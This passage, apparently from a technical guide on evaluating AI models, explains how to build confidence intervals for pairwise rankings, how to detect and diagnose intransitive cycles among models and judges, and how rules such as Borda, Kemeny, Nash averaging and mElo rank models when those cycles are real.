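where *p* is the win rate. Twenty matches between equal models leave a 95% interval of about ±152 points. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy-game tournament, had such wide Bradley–Terry intervals that its top three models overlapped. It calls for at least 20 matches per pairing, with sides swapped, before anyone treats the ranking as stable. Even that would leave close rivals unresolved unless results against shared opponents added a great deal.

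With more than two models, there are two common ways to get intervals. One is the bootstrap, the repeated resampling of prompts or matches described in the previous section. The other, the "sandwich" method, computes the intervals from one fit, with the covariance matrix:

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

H measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks, and J measures how much individual matches pull the estimates in different directions. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and the matches are independent, H equals J and the expression reduces to the standard H⁻¹. If models answer the same prompts repeatedly, the analyst should sum each prompt's contributions before computing J.

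Chiang and colleagues preferred the sandwich method because its intervals were smaller in large samples. LMArena, the company that now runs the leaderboard, says it switched from the bootstrap to a closed-form method in July 2025 and that the two gave nearly the same intervals. It has since released its code as a free package, Arena-Rank, which includes the weighting and the intervals.

Sandwich intervals remain valid when the Bradley–Terry model is false, but they then cover the strengths that best fit the chosen mix of pairings, and don't account for the error from choosing a bad mix. Tang, Wang and Jin simulated 10,000 matches in their five-player example and computed bootstrap intervals of 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2's strength and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3's. These intervals are far apart and in the wrong order, and more matches on the same schedule would narrow them without correcting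 the order.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A model's rank depends on every model's rating, so its uncertainty can't be calculated from that model's rating interval alone. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which runs from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit.

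| Model | Rating | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1510 | 1500–1520 | 1–2 |
| O | 1500 | 1460–1540 | 1–3 |
| N | 1485 | 1475–1495 | 2–3 |

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Under this rule, models M and N can tie even when M's whole rating interval lies above N's. This happens if a third model, O, has played so few matches that it could rank anywhere, because M would be second if O came first and N would be second if O came last. A safety team choosing between M and N should ignore the overlap.

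Separate 95% intervals are also too narrow for statements about a whole ranking. As with testing many pairs, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of intervals. If 20 intervals were independent, at least one would miss its true value 64% of the time. Chiang and colleagues therefore derive ranks from a joint confidence set, which covers all the ratings at once with the stated probability. A simpler method is to divide the 5% error rate equally among the 20 models, which makes each interval about 54% wider.

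A developer choosing between two models should compute an interval for the difference between their ratings. If two independent ratings each have an interval of ±10 points, the interval for their difference is about ±14. The separate intervals, however, overlap until the ratings are 20 points apart. If the ratings differ by 17, a reader who checks for overlap would call the models tied, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

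## Finding cycles and telling them from noise

Ratings alone don't reveal a cycle, so a developer has to look for one in the win-rate matrix. A cycle there may be a real property of the models, or it may come from too few matches or from the judging, both of which the developer can fix.

### What produces a cycle

Chance alone produces many cycles. If three models are equally safe and a coin flip decides each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. More matches don't lower that rate if the models are equal, because the majority in each pair is still a coin flip. Among 20 equal models, 285 of the 1,140 possible trios would form cycles on average. Models with a true order produce fewer cycles. If A beats B and B beats C 55% of the time each, and A beats C 60% of the time, a tournament with 85 prompts per pair shows a false cycle about 5%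 of the time.

Position bias can create a cycle that persists however many matches the models play. Suppose models A, B and C are equally honest and the judge picks the first answer it sees 60% of the time. If the software always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, each model wins 60% of its matches against the next. Showing every pair equally often in both orders returns all three win rates to 50%.

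A judge can also create a cycle by deciding different pairs on different criteria. Suppose a judge compares three models on honesty. A's answers contain three false claims, B's two and C's one, but A is the least overconfident and C the most. The judge overlooks a difference of one false claim and goes by overconfidence, so A beats B and B beats C. But the judge notices a difference of two, so C beats A.

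Pooling results across topics can produce a cycle even when the verdicts within each topic are consistent. Suppose a judge ranks the models A, B, C on medical prompts, B, C, A on legal prompts and C, A, B on financial prompts, and each topic supplies a third of the prompts. A beats B on two-thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. The cycle lasts as long as every topic supplies less than half of the prompts, so a developer can create or remove it by changing the mix. Pooling verdicts from three judges can also produce a cycle, even if each judge ranks the models consistently.

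In adversarial matches, a cycle can reflect real differences between the models. Suppose A's attack on B succeeds 80% of the time, as do B's attack on C and C's attack on A, while attacks in the other three pairings succeed 40% of the time. If the two models in each pair attack equally often, A beats B in 80% of games as the attacker and 60% as the defender, or 70% overall. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. A better judge or more matches would confirm this cycle, not remove it.

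### Counting circular triads

The oldest test, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, counts circular triads, or groups of three models that form a cycle. In a full round-robin without tied pairs, any longer cycle includes three models that form a cycle themselves, so checking groups of three is enough to tell whether any cycle exists.

1. For each pair, record which model won more matches.
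2. For each model i, count the opponents it beat, sᵢ.
3. With K models, compute the number of circular triads:

   T = K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

4. Divide T by its largest possible value, which is K(K² − 1)/24 for odd K and K(K² − 4)/24 for even K. One minus this ratio is the coefficient of consistency. It is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible.

The formula works because a trio without a cycle contains one model that beats both others, and sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 is the number of trios in which model i does so. In the running example (A beats B 80%, B beats C 80%, C beats A 60%), each model beats one opponent, so T is 1 and the coefficient is 0. If five models beat 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 opponents, T is 10 − 7 = 3. The maximum T for five models is 5, so the coefficient is 0.4. Coin flips would give 2.5 circular triads on average, so these results are no more consistent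 than chance.

For incomplete schedules, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) finds the share of circular trios among those in which all three pairs met, then scales it up to all trios. This estimate is unbiased if every pair was equally likely to meet, regardless of results. A Swiss system breaks that condition because it tends to pair models with similar records, which are the most likely to form cycles by chance.

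Counting triads ignores margins, so a pair that finished 51–49 counts as much as one that finished 90–10. The baseline of one in four also assumes that the three pairs' results are independent. They aren't in a round-robin on shared prompts, because A's answer to each prompt is compared with both B's and C's. If three equal models answer many prompts and the judge ranks the three answers to each prompt consistently, the chance of a majority cycle is only about 9%.

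### Comparing the Bradley–Terry fit with a free fit

A test that uses the margins compares two descriptions of the results. The Bradley–Terry fit has K − 1 free strengths, while a free fit gives every pair its own win rate and so reproduces the matrix exactly. The test statistic measures how much worse Bradley–Terry does:

G² = 2 Σ w × ln(w/e)

The sum covers both models in every pair. For each model, w is the number of matches it won against the other, and e is the number Bradley–Terry predicts. This table applies the formula to the running example with 100 matches per pair.

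| Pair | First model's wins | Bradley–Terry prediction | Contribution to G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80 | 56.7 | 24.1 |
| B against C | 80 | 56.7 | 24.1 |
| A against C | 40 | 63.3 | 22.2 |

G² totals about 70. If Bradley–Terry were true and the matches independent, G² would follow a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters in the free fit. For K models that number is K(K − 1)/2 − (K − 1) = (K − 1)(K − 2)/2. With three models there is one degree of freedom, and G² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance can't explain this misfit. In an incomplete schedule, the degrees of freedom are the number of pairs that met minus (K − 1).

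A single test of all the models can miss a small cycle. With twenty models, the test has 171 degrees of freedom, and detecting one cycle of three among otherwise consistent results takes about six and a half times as many matches per pair as testing that trio alone. A developer who cares about the top three models should test those three as a group. The developer has to choose the trio before seeing the results, or test it on new prompts, because some of the 1,140 possible trios will look cyclic by chance.

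The chi-squared distribution is also unreliable when pairs have few matches or very lopsided results, both of which are likely in safety tournaments. Simulation from the fitted model avoids this problem:

1. Fit Bradley–Terry to the real results and compute G².
2. For each pair, simulate the number of matches it actually played, using the fitted win probability.
3. Fit Bradley–Terry to the simulated results and compute G² again.
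4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of simulations in which G² is at least as large as the real value.

The same simulation can estimate how many circular triads noise alone would produce, or the level of any other measure of cyclicity. It still assumes that matches are independent, and repeated answers to the same prompts can badly violate that assumption. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, simulated a related test of whether all competitors are equally strong, using nine comparisons per pair. The test's false positive rate was 5% when the comparisons were independent, but 59% when comparisons of the same pair had a correlation of only 0.1.

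When models have answered shared or repeated prompts, resampling whole prompts is safer, as it is for rating intervals. For each resample, the developer adds the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. Under Bradley–Terry, this sum is zero. If the middle 95% of the resampled sums lies entirely above or below zero, the trio does not fit Bradley–Terry.

### Splitting the results into a ranking and a cycle

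The tests above show whether Bradley–Terry fails, but large data sets can make a trivial failure significant. HodgeRank, a method from 2011, measures the size of the failure by splitting the results into a part that a ranking can explain and a cyclic part that no ranking can. For a balanced round-robin, the steps are:

1. Convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Set each model's strength to the average of its log-odds against all K models, counting zero against itself.
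3. Subtract the difference between two models' strengths from their log-odds. The remainder is the cyclic part.
4. Divide the sum of the squared remainders by the sum of the squared log-odds. The result is the cyclic share.

In the running example, the log-odds are 1.386 for A over B, 1.386 for B over C and 0.405 for C over A. A's strength is (1.386 − 0.405)/3, or +0.33, while B's is 0 and C's is −0.33.

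| Pair | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.65 | 1.06 |

The cyclic part is 1.06 on each side of the triangle, measured from A to B, B to C and C to A. For three models, the cyclic share follows from a formula given by Luo and Liu. It is the square of the sum of the log-odds around the loop, divided by three times the sum of their squares. Here that is 10.10/12.02, so about 84% of the variation is cyclic, and the order A, B, C is based on the other 16%.

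If some pairs played more matches than others, the developer instead finds the strengths by least squares, weighting each pair by its number of matches. If one model won every match in a pair, the log-odds are infinite, so analysts often add half a win to each side first. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) builds the same split into a Bayesian form of the Bradley–Terry model.

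The cyclic share can be large even when there is no cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies judges who notice some differences more easily than others. In one example, A is the best answer and C the worst, but the judge readily sees that B is better than C and barely notices that A is better than either. Suppose A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time. The better answer wins most matches in every pair, yet 31% of the variation is cyclic. A balanced Bradley–Terry fit also ranks B first, because B wins 64% of its matches overall and A only 60%. In a safety tournament, a model could be underrated in this way if its advantage is avoiding subtle errors that judges tend to miss.

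The developer also needs a noise level for the cyclic share, because a finite sample shows some cyclic variation even when the models have a true order. Xing measured the share and its noise level on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes after dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Simulations from the fitted Bradley–Terry model gave 2.5% on average, and only 0.8% of them reached the observed value. G² was 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom, with a similar p-value. The departure from Bradley–Terry is therefore probably real, but noise alone would produce more than half of the observed cyclic share.

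Luo and Liu instead use the split to test whether the results contain any ranking at all. Their test keeps the size of each pair's margin, reverses the directions at random and checks how often the ranking part comes out as large as in the real data. For three models with equal margins, six of the eight patterns of wins are consistent with an order, so a consistent order among three models is no evidence of a true ranking. If one model belongs to eleven separate trios and all eleven are consistent, the p-value falls to (3/4)¹¹, or about 4%.

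They applied the test to Arena votes split by language. Among eight models in the LLaMA family, one set of scores explained 79.8% of the variation, compared with an average of 26.4% for random directions. For the Pythia family, an ordinary Bradley–Terry test found differences in strength, but their test did not find a ranking. A ranking may still exist, and their test had less power than the ordinary one in simulations where the Bradley–Terry assumptions held.

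### Confirming a cycle and finding its cause

Bradley–Terry can fail without a cycle, so a developer who wants to claim a cycle has to show that each of the three models beats the next more than half the time. This takes more data than rejecting Bradley–Terry. If each model beats the next 55% of the time, about 260 independent matches per pair give an 80% chance of a significant G². An 80% chance that all three win rates differ significantly from 50% takes about 1,170 matches per pair. With 784 matches per pair, each win rate has an 80% chance of differing significantly from 50%, but all three would do so only about half the time.

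Once new prompts have confirmed the cycle, each possible cause has its own check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Compute the matrix from verdicts balanced over both orders | The cycle disappears |
| Changing criteria | Ask for a separate verdict on each criterion | Each criterion gives a consistent order |
| Pooled prompts or judges | Compute a matrix for each topic and each judge | The separate matrices have different orders and no cycle |
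| Real strengths and weaknesses | Score each attack by a fixed rule, with balanced roles | The cycle remains, and specific attacks explain it |

These checks divide the data, so each part needs enough matches. If a cycle disappears in a matrix with 50 matches per pair, the smaller sample may be the only reason.

### How consistent judges are on single prompts

Language-model judges produce many cycles on individual prompts. Xu and colleagues had two judges compare the answers of three models on each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged each judge's preferences, and counted the prompts with non-transitive verdicts.

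| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (clear gaps) | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.5% | 20.9% |

If coin flips decided the three verdicts, they would form a cycle 25% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent than that, even when the models it was judging differed clearly. On over 96% of prompts, the order of the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, and its cycles were most frequent when all three models were closely matched.

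Position bias explains part of the non-transitivity. The more GPT-4-Turbo's preferences changed with the order of the two answers, the more often its verdicts formed a cycle. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts gave 17–44% fewer non-transitive prompts than judging each pair once in random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, however, averaging made cycles slightly more common. Its two verdicts often cancelled out, leaving an average near 50%, where tiny differences could decide the winner.

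Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles occurred on prompts where all three verdicts stayed the same whichever response came first, so position bias can't be the only cause. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge's criteria shift between pairs. Giving the judge a checklist reduced the cycles slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

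In more recent work that does not rank AI models, Pokharel and colleagues also found inconsistent judges. They had three small open-weight models decide which of two people should get housing or emergency care first. Llama 3 8B had the fewest circular triads on all four data sets. Qwen2.5 7B ranked people most consistently from run to run on all four, although it had the most circular triads on three of them. A low triad count therefore doesn't mean that a second run will give the same ranking, or that the judge is right.

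The same study reports that the share of circular triads stayed about the same as the number of people grew, whereas it would shrink quickly in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced strengths. The researchers conclude that the judges don't behave like that model. But they drew the smaller groups at random from the larger ones. A random trio from a random subset is a random trio from the whole set, so the expected share is constant under any model, including Bradley–Terry.

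Stronger evidence against a single noisy ranking comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Its researchers tested seven open-weight models, including the 2026 releases Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, on 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They used a test that doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry curve:

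1. Order the items by average win rate.
2. For every trio in that order, measure how far the first item's win rate against the third falls short of strong stochastic transitivity, counting zero if it doesn't. The running example falls short by 40 percentage points.
3. Average these shortfalls and compare the result with simulations in which win rates depend only on the gap between two items' scores, through a curve estimated from the data.

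The test rejected the hypothesis of a single noisy ranking for nearly every combination of model and task, and the inconsistencies remained significant when the researchers held the prompt wording and presentation order fixed.

The researchers propose that a model switches between several consistent orderings, so its cycles would come from pooling those orderings within one judge. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third by population in two of its inferred orderings and 41st in the main one. A mixture of orderings often predicted held-out pairs better than one ordering did, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. Switching can't be the whole explanation, because one ordering was enough to model Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas, yet they still contained significant violations of transitivity.

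### How common cycles between models are

Cycles on single prompts matter for a ranking only if they remain after averaging over prompts, and most don't. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all the prompts, though a few appeared when Xu and colleagues used random order and a single call per comparison. The debate and humour tournaments described earlier fit this pattern, with one marginal violation of transitivity in role-balanced debates and no cycles among nine models' jokes.

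*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller null result. It ranked four frontier models at classifying statements by Japanese companies, under 45 combinations of instructions, temperature and metric. It treated each combination as a vote and found no cycles and a clear winner, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But four models form only four trios, and deciding each pair by coin flip would produce no cycle 37.5% of the time. The margins are better evidence than the absence of cycles. Claude won 67–82% of its comparisons with each rival, and every other pair was at least 60–40.

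In the human votes from Chatbot Arena that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses, GPT-4 beats every other selected model, but no total order fits the whole matrix of win rates. The win rates are raw, so some of the violations may be due to chance. Xing's analysis suggests that the systematic part is small, which is consistent with the earlier finding that giving every pair its own win rate did not improve predictions of Arena votes.

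The highest figure comes from a different kind of tournament, in which one model beats another if it does better on most of the chosen metrics. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used this rule and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The table shows how three models ranked on formal logic.

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
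| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The three criteria rank the models in the three rotated orders from the pooling example.

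The figure of 51 makes cycles look more common than they are, because a subject counted if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle among any three models. With 23 models, that gives up to 35,420 chances per subject. Across 198,702 combinations of subject, models and metrics, the majority results were transitive 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. They were always transitive with three measures of accuracy, but only 80.8% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. A developer who combines measures by majority should therefore expect few cycles if they all measure harmlessness, and more if they cover harmlessness, helpfulness and speed.

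None of these studies looked for cycles between AI models on harmlessness, honesty or resistance to attack. The studies of moral dilemmas and triage decisions are closest in subject, but they ranked people rather than models. For general quality, the evidence suggests that outright cycles between models are rare once a tournament balances presentation order and averages over hundreds of prompts. They seem most likely among models of similar strength. Safety tournaments could have more cycles if models fail on different topics or if attacks work only against particular models.

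One common way of scoring safety rules out majority cycles. All models answer the same prompts, a judge marks each answer safe or unsafe without seeing the others, and a model wins a match when its answer is safe and its opponent's is not. For any two models A and B, A's wins minus B's wins equals B's failures minus A's failures, because the prompts on which both fail cancel out. The model with fewer failures therefore always wins more of their matches, so the majority results follow the order of the failure rates. A majority cycle is possible only if the judge compares answers directly or recognises degrees of harm, or if different pairs of models face different prompts or attacks.

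## Ranking the models when the cycles are real

Suppose new prompts have confirmed the cycle in the running example, and no flaw in the judging explains it. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80%, and C beats A 60%. The developer still has to report which model is safest. Some ranking rules produce an order despite the cycle, some declare a tie, and others replace the single order with several numbers or with groups of models.

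### Averages, opponents beaten and worst opponents

Voting theory calls the balanced round-robin ranking the Borda rule. It puts A first, with an average win rate of 60%, but adding an exact copy of C would put B first.

The same thing happens on real benchmarks. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on a history test by averaging their ranks for accuracy, response time and output length, which is a Borda count with the three metrics as voters. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had outranked. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

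The Copeland rule counts the opponents each model beats more than half the time. In the example, every model beats one opponent, so all three tie. The rule ignores margins, so C's 60–40 result against A counts as much as either 80–20 result. Adding a copy of a model can also change the ranking. With a second C in the field, B beats two opponents and ranks first alone.

A developer can also rank models by their lowest win rate against any opponent. A's lowest is 40%, while B's and C's are both 20%, so A ranks first. This method suits a user who is worried about the worst case, particularly if the opponents are attackers who can choose their target. When a match compares two answers, the figure means only that no other entrant's answers would look safer than A's on more than 60% of prompts, compared with 80% for B and C.

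An exact copy of an entrant never changes the worst-opponent order, but the rule can give first place to a model that loses to everyone. Suppose P, Q and R form a cycle of 80–20 results, and each of them beats X 55% of the time. X's worst result is 45% and the others' is 20%, so X ranks first. The rule also relies on the noisiest part of the data. A model that is truly level with 19 opponents, and plays each of them 85 times, will have a worst result of about 40% by chance.

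### The order that contradicts the fewest results

The Kemeny rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest matches. With 100 matches per pair, the six possible orders compare as follows.

| Order | Matches contradicted, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 |
| B, C, A | 140 |
| C, A, B | 140 |
| A, C, B | 160 |
| B, A, C | 160 |
| C, B, A | 200 |

The order A, B, C comes first because it contradicts only the narrowest majority, C's 60–40 result against A. If the developer counts contradicted majorities and ignores their size, the top three orders in the table tie, with one contradiction each.

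The two versions of the Kemeny ranking often disagree in larger fields. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) weighted each pair by its log-odds and generated random win-rate matrices that could contain cycles. The order that contradicted the fewest majorities was not the best weighted order in 14.7% of matrices with four competitors and 63.6% of those with 32. A developer who reports a Kemeny ranking therefore has to say which version it is.

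Finding the best order is hard in general, but that rarely matters for AI models. An exact method takes roughly *n* × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 models that is about 21 million steps, which a computer can do quickly, but for 150 models the method is infeasible.

Kemeny's order is less sensitive to copies than Borda's, but enough copies can still change it. With one extra copy of C, the order A, B, C still wins. With two, it ties with B, C, A, and with three, B, C, A wins. Kemeny's order can also hide how close the decision was. A reader who sees only A, B, C doesn't learn that C beats A, so the developer should list the majorities that the order overrides.

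### What no rule can combine

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that these difficulties have no general solution. Treat each prompt, judge or metric as a voter that ranks the models. With at least three models and two voters, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- The rule always returns a consistent order.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the rule.
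- No single voter decides every comparison.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two models.

Borda violates the last condition, which is why Llama-2 could change Claude's position. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies the condition but can produce a cycle.

The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real ones may have more structure. Majority results form no cycle if the models can be lined up from most cautious to most permissive and each criterion has one preferred point on that line, with models ranking lower the further they are from it on either side. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU. In 1,426 of them, a line with this property existed for all 57 subjects. A developer who combines harmlessness with helpfulness can run the same check before choosing a rule.

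### Equilibrium ratings

Equilibrium ratings are based on a game in which two players each secretly enter one of the three models, and the models then play a match. A player who always enters A will lose 60% of the time once the opponent learns to enter C. Similarly, C usually loses to B, and B usually loses to A. The safest plan is to choose at random, using the equilibrium mix, which is the set of proportions that no single model can beat more than half the time.

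For three models in a cycle, each model's share of the mix is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B's win rate against C is 30 points above 50%, C's against A is 10 points above, and A's against B is 30 points above. The shares of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 30:10:30, or 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7. A model's rating is its average win rate against this mix, counting a match against itself as 50%.

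| | Against A (3/7) | Against B (1/7) | Against C (3/7) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| **B** | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| **C** | 60% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

All three ratings have to be equal, because if one model in the mix did better than the others, a player would enter it more often, and the mix would no longer be an equilibrium.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method for AI systems under the name Nash averaging. Their version uses log-odds instead of win rates, which changes the shares slightly, to 43.6%, 12.8% and 43.6%. When a game has several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Voting theorists call the version based on majority margins a maximal lottery.

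The main advantage is that adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings. If a company enters C twice, the two copies split C's share and every rating stays at 50%. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this property clone invariance in *Deviation Ratings* and argue that it lets organisers include all their data without removing duplicates. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but successive releases from one company are usually near-copies.

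### What equilibrium ratings leave out

When one model beats all the others, it makes up the whole equilibrium mix. The ratings are then win rates against that model, just as if the developer had used it as a fixed baseline. Suppose A beats C 60% of the time, so that the majority result for every pair fits the order A, B, C. The equilibrium ratings are 50% for A, 40% for C and 20% for B, so C ranks above B even though B wins 80% of their matches.

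A small change in results can also change the ratings sharply. If C beats A 51% of the time, the three models form a cycle and each is rated 50%. If A instead beats C 51% of the time, B's rating drops to 20%, although none of B's results has changed. The Borda scores for A and C would move by only one point. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even one takes about 19,600 matches, so few tournaments would be large enough to show which case applies.

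The shares in the mix should not be read as a ranking. If A improves and beats B 90% of the time instead of 80%, A's share falls from 43% to 37.5%, while C's rises from 43% to 50%. C gains because it beats A, and A is now a more attractive choice. If a developer published the shares as safety scores, A's score would fall because A had improved.

A mix does have a direct use if a company can assign its users to models at random. No single model would then look safer than the mix on more than half of the prompts. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) warns that this guarantee holds for the whole population and can fail badly for a group within it. The study split LMArena votes by prompt language and computed a mix that protects the worst-off language, which substantially raised the lowest win rate. A safety team whose models behave differently across languages would have the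 same reason to split its results by language.

Equilibrium methods can also weight the tests. Balduzzi and colleagues applied theirs to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games, with an imaginary opponent choosing the hardest mix of games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. That result depends on the games that received weight, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such a rating may use only a few tasks even when data is plentiful. The developer also cannot give important tasks more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from the user and works best with a diverse set of entrants.

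### Equilibria that include the prompts

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a three-player game that protects a ranking against duplicated prompts as well as duplicated models.

1. A "prompt player" picks a prompt, while a "king" and a "rebel" each pick a model.
2. A judge compares the two answers. The king scores between −1 and 1, and the rebel gets the opposite score. If both picked the same model, the rebel gets −1.
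3. The prompt player scores the size of the win, whichever model won.
4. A solver finds an equilibrium. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain or lose by switching to it.

A three-player game can have many equilibria that give different ratings, just as traffic is stable whether everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right. The researchers choose among these equilibria with a measure of evenness that counts identical options once. Marris and colleagues avoid the choice by computing how much a player would lose by deviating from the most stable equilibrium, a quantity that is always unique.

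Liu, Gemp and colleagues tested their method on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. On the original prompts, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen sharply, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. The researchers caution that Gemini 1.5 Pro, as both judge and top-ranked contestant, may have favoured itself. That doesn't affect the test of copies, because both rankings used the same judge.

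This stability is desirable if a rival submitted the copies to damage Gemini's score. But if the prompts repeat because users often ask such questions, the repetition is evidence about how much harm the model would do, and a safety ranking should count it.

The prompt player's score creates a further problem for safety. If every model responds to a prompt with the same dangerous instructions, the prompt doesn't separate the models, so it scores nothing and gets no useful weight. An attack that works on every model would therefore hardly affect the ratings. The method also needs many judgements. The researchers collected eight per prompt for each of the 136 pairs of models, or 544,000 in total.

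### Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard

Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, uses an equilibrium rating on a public leaderboard. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents a Werewolf leaderboard on which Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in January 2026. The technical paper, *Game Arena* (2026), reports ratings from 31,472 games, with intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. A model with a rating of zero breaks even.

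The paper splits each model's net rating into contributions from its roles. For the two Gemini models, the contributions were positive both as werewolves and on the villagers' side, while GPT-5 mini's were strongly negative in every role. In the three-model game above, no model can do better than break even against the mix, so Kaggle's rule must set up the game differently. Its ratings therefore aren't comparable with those from a plain Nash average.

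Kelly presents the game as a test of both deception and its detection, so a safety team should read the role contributions separately, as with the other Werewolf ratings, and ignore the net rating.

### More than one strength per model

Another approach is to keep a strength for each model and add numbers that describe the cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues call their version multidimensional Elo, or mElo. In its simplest form, each model has a rating *r* and two further numbers, *x* and *y*:

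log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

On the running example, this gives the same split into a ranking and a cycle as HodgeRank. C's Elo rating is 114 points below A's, but the cyclic part adds 184 points for C when the two meet. C is therefore 70 points ahead, which gives the correct 60% chance of beating A.

The researchers tried mElo on eight Go programs. Three of them, two versions of AlphaGo (labeled G1 and G2 in the table) and a separate program called Zen, formed a cycle much like the one in the example.

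| | Actual | Elo's prediction | mElo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 beats G2 | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| G2 beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats G1 | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, and mElo predicted the right one in all three. Some of that improvement is automatic, because mElo has more parameters. With only three models, it can reproduce any set of win rates, so a perfect fit is not evidence in its favour. The extra parameters may also add little when cycles are weak, as they seem to be in Chatbot Arena votes.

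Liu, Chen and Yan looked at 3,600 small sets of results, each with seven models and five questions. Two numbers per model, without a separate rating, captured 89.2% of the variation in log-odds. In sets with a cycle, the gap between the best weighted Kemeny score and the score of the order they derived from these numbers was 44% smaller than the gap for the Borda order. However, this comparison is scored by Kemeny's own criterion, and with five questions per set, many of the cycles may be noise.

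The richer model is more useful for predicting matches than for choosing a winner. If a developer sorts by *r* alone, the ranking again depends on an average over the entrants, which copies of a model can distort.

### Separate rankings for each kind of prompt

If the cycle comes from pooling topics, the developer can give each model one strength per topic. In the earlier example of medical, legal and financial prompts, a hospital can use the medical ranking and ignore the cycle. For a buyer with mixed needs, the predicted win rate is the average of the topic win rates, weighted by how often the buyer will use the models for each topic.

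Ranking models separately on three topics takes three times as many matches as one pooled ranking for the same precision. *Polyrating*, a free software package from eth-sri, fits Elo, Glicko, TrueSkill and multivariate ratings.

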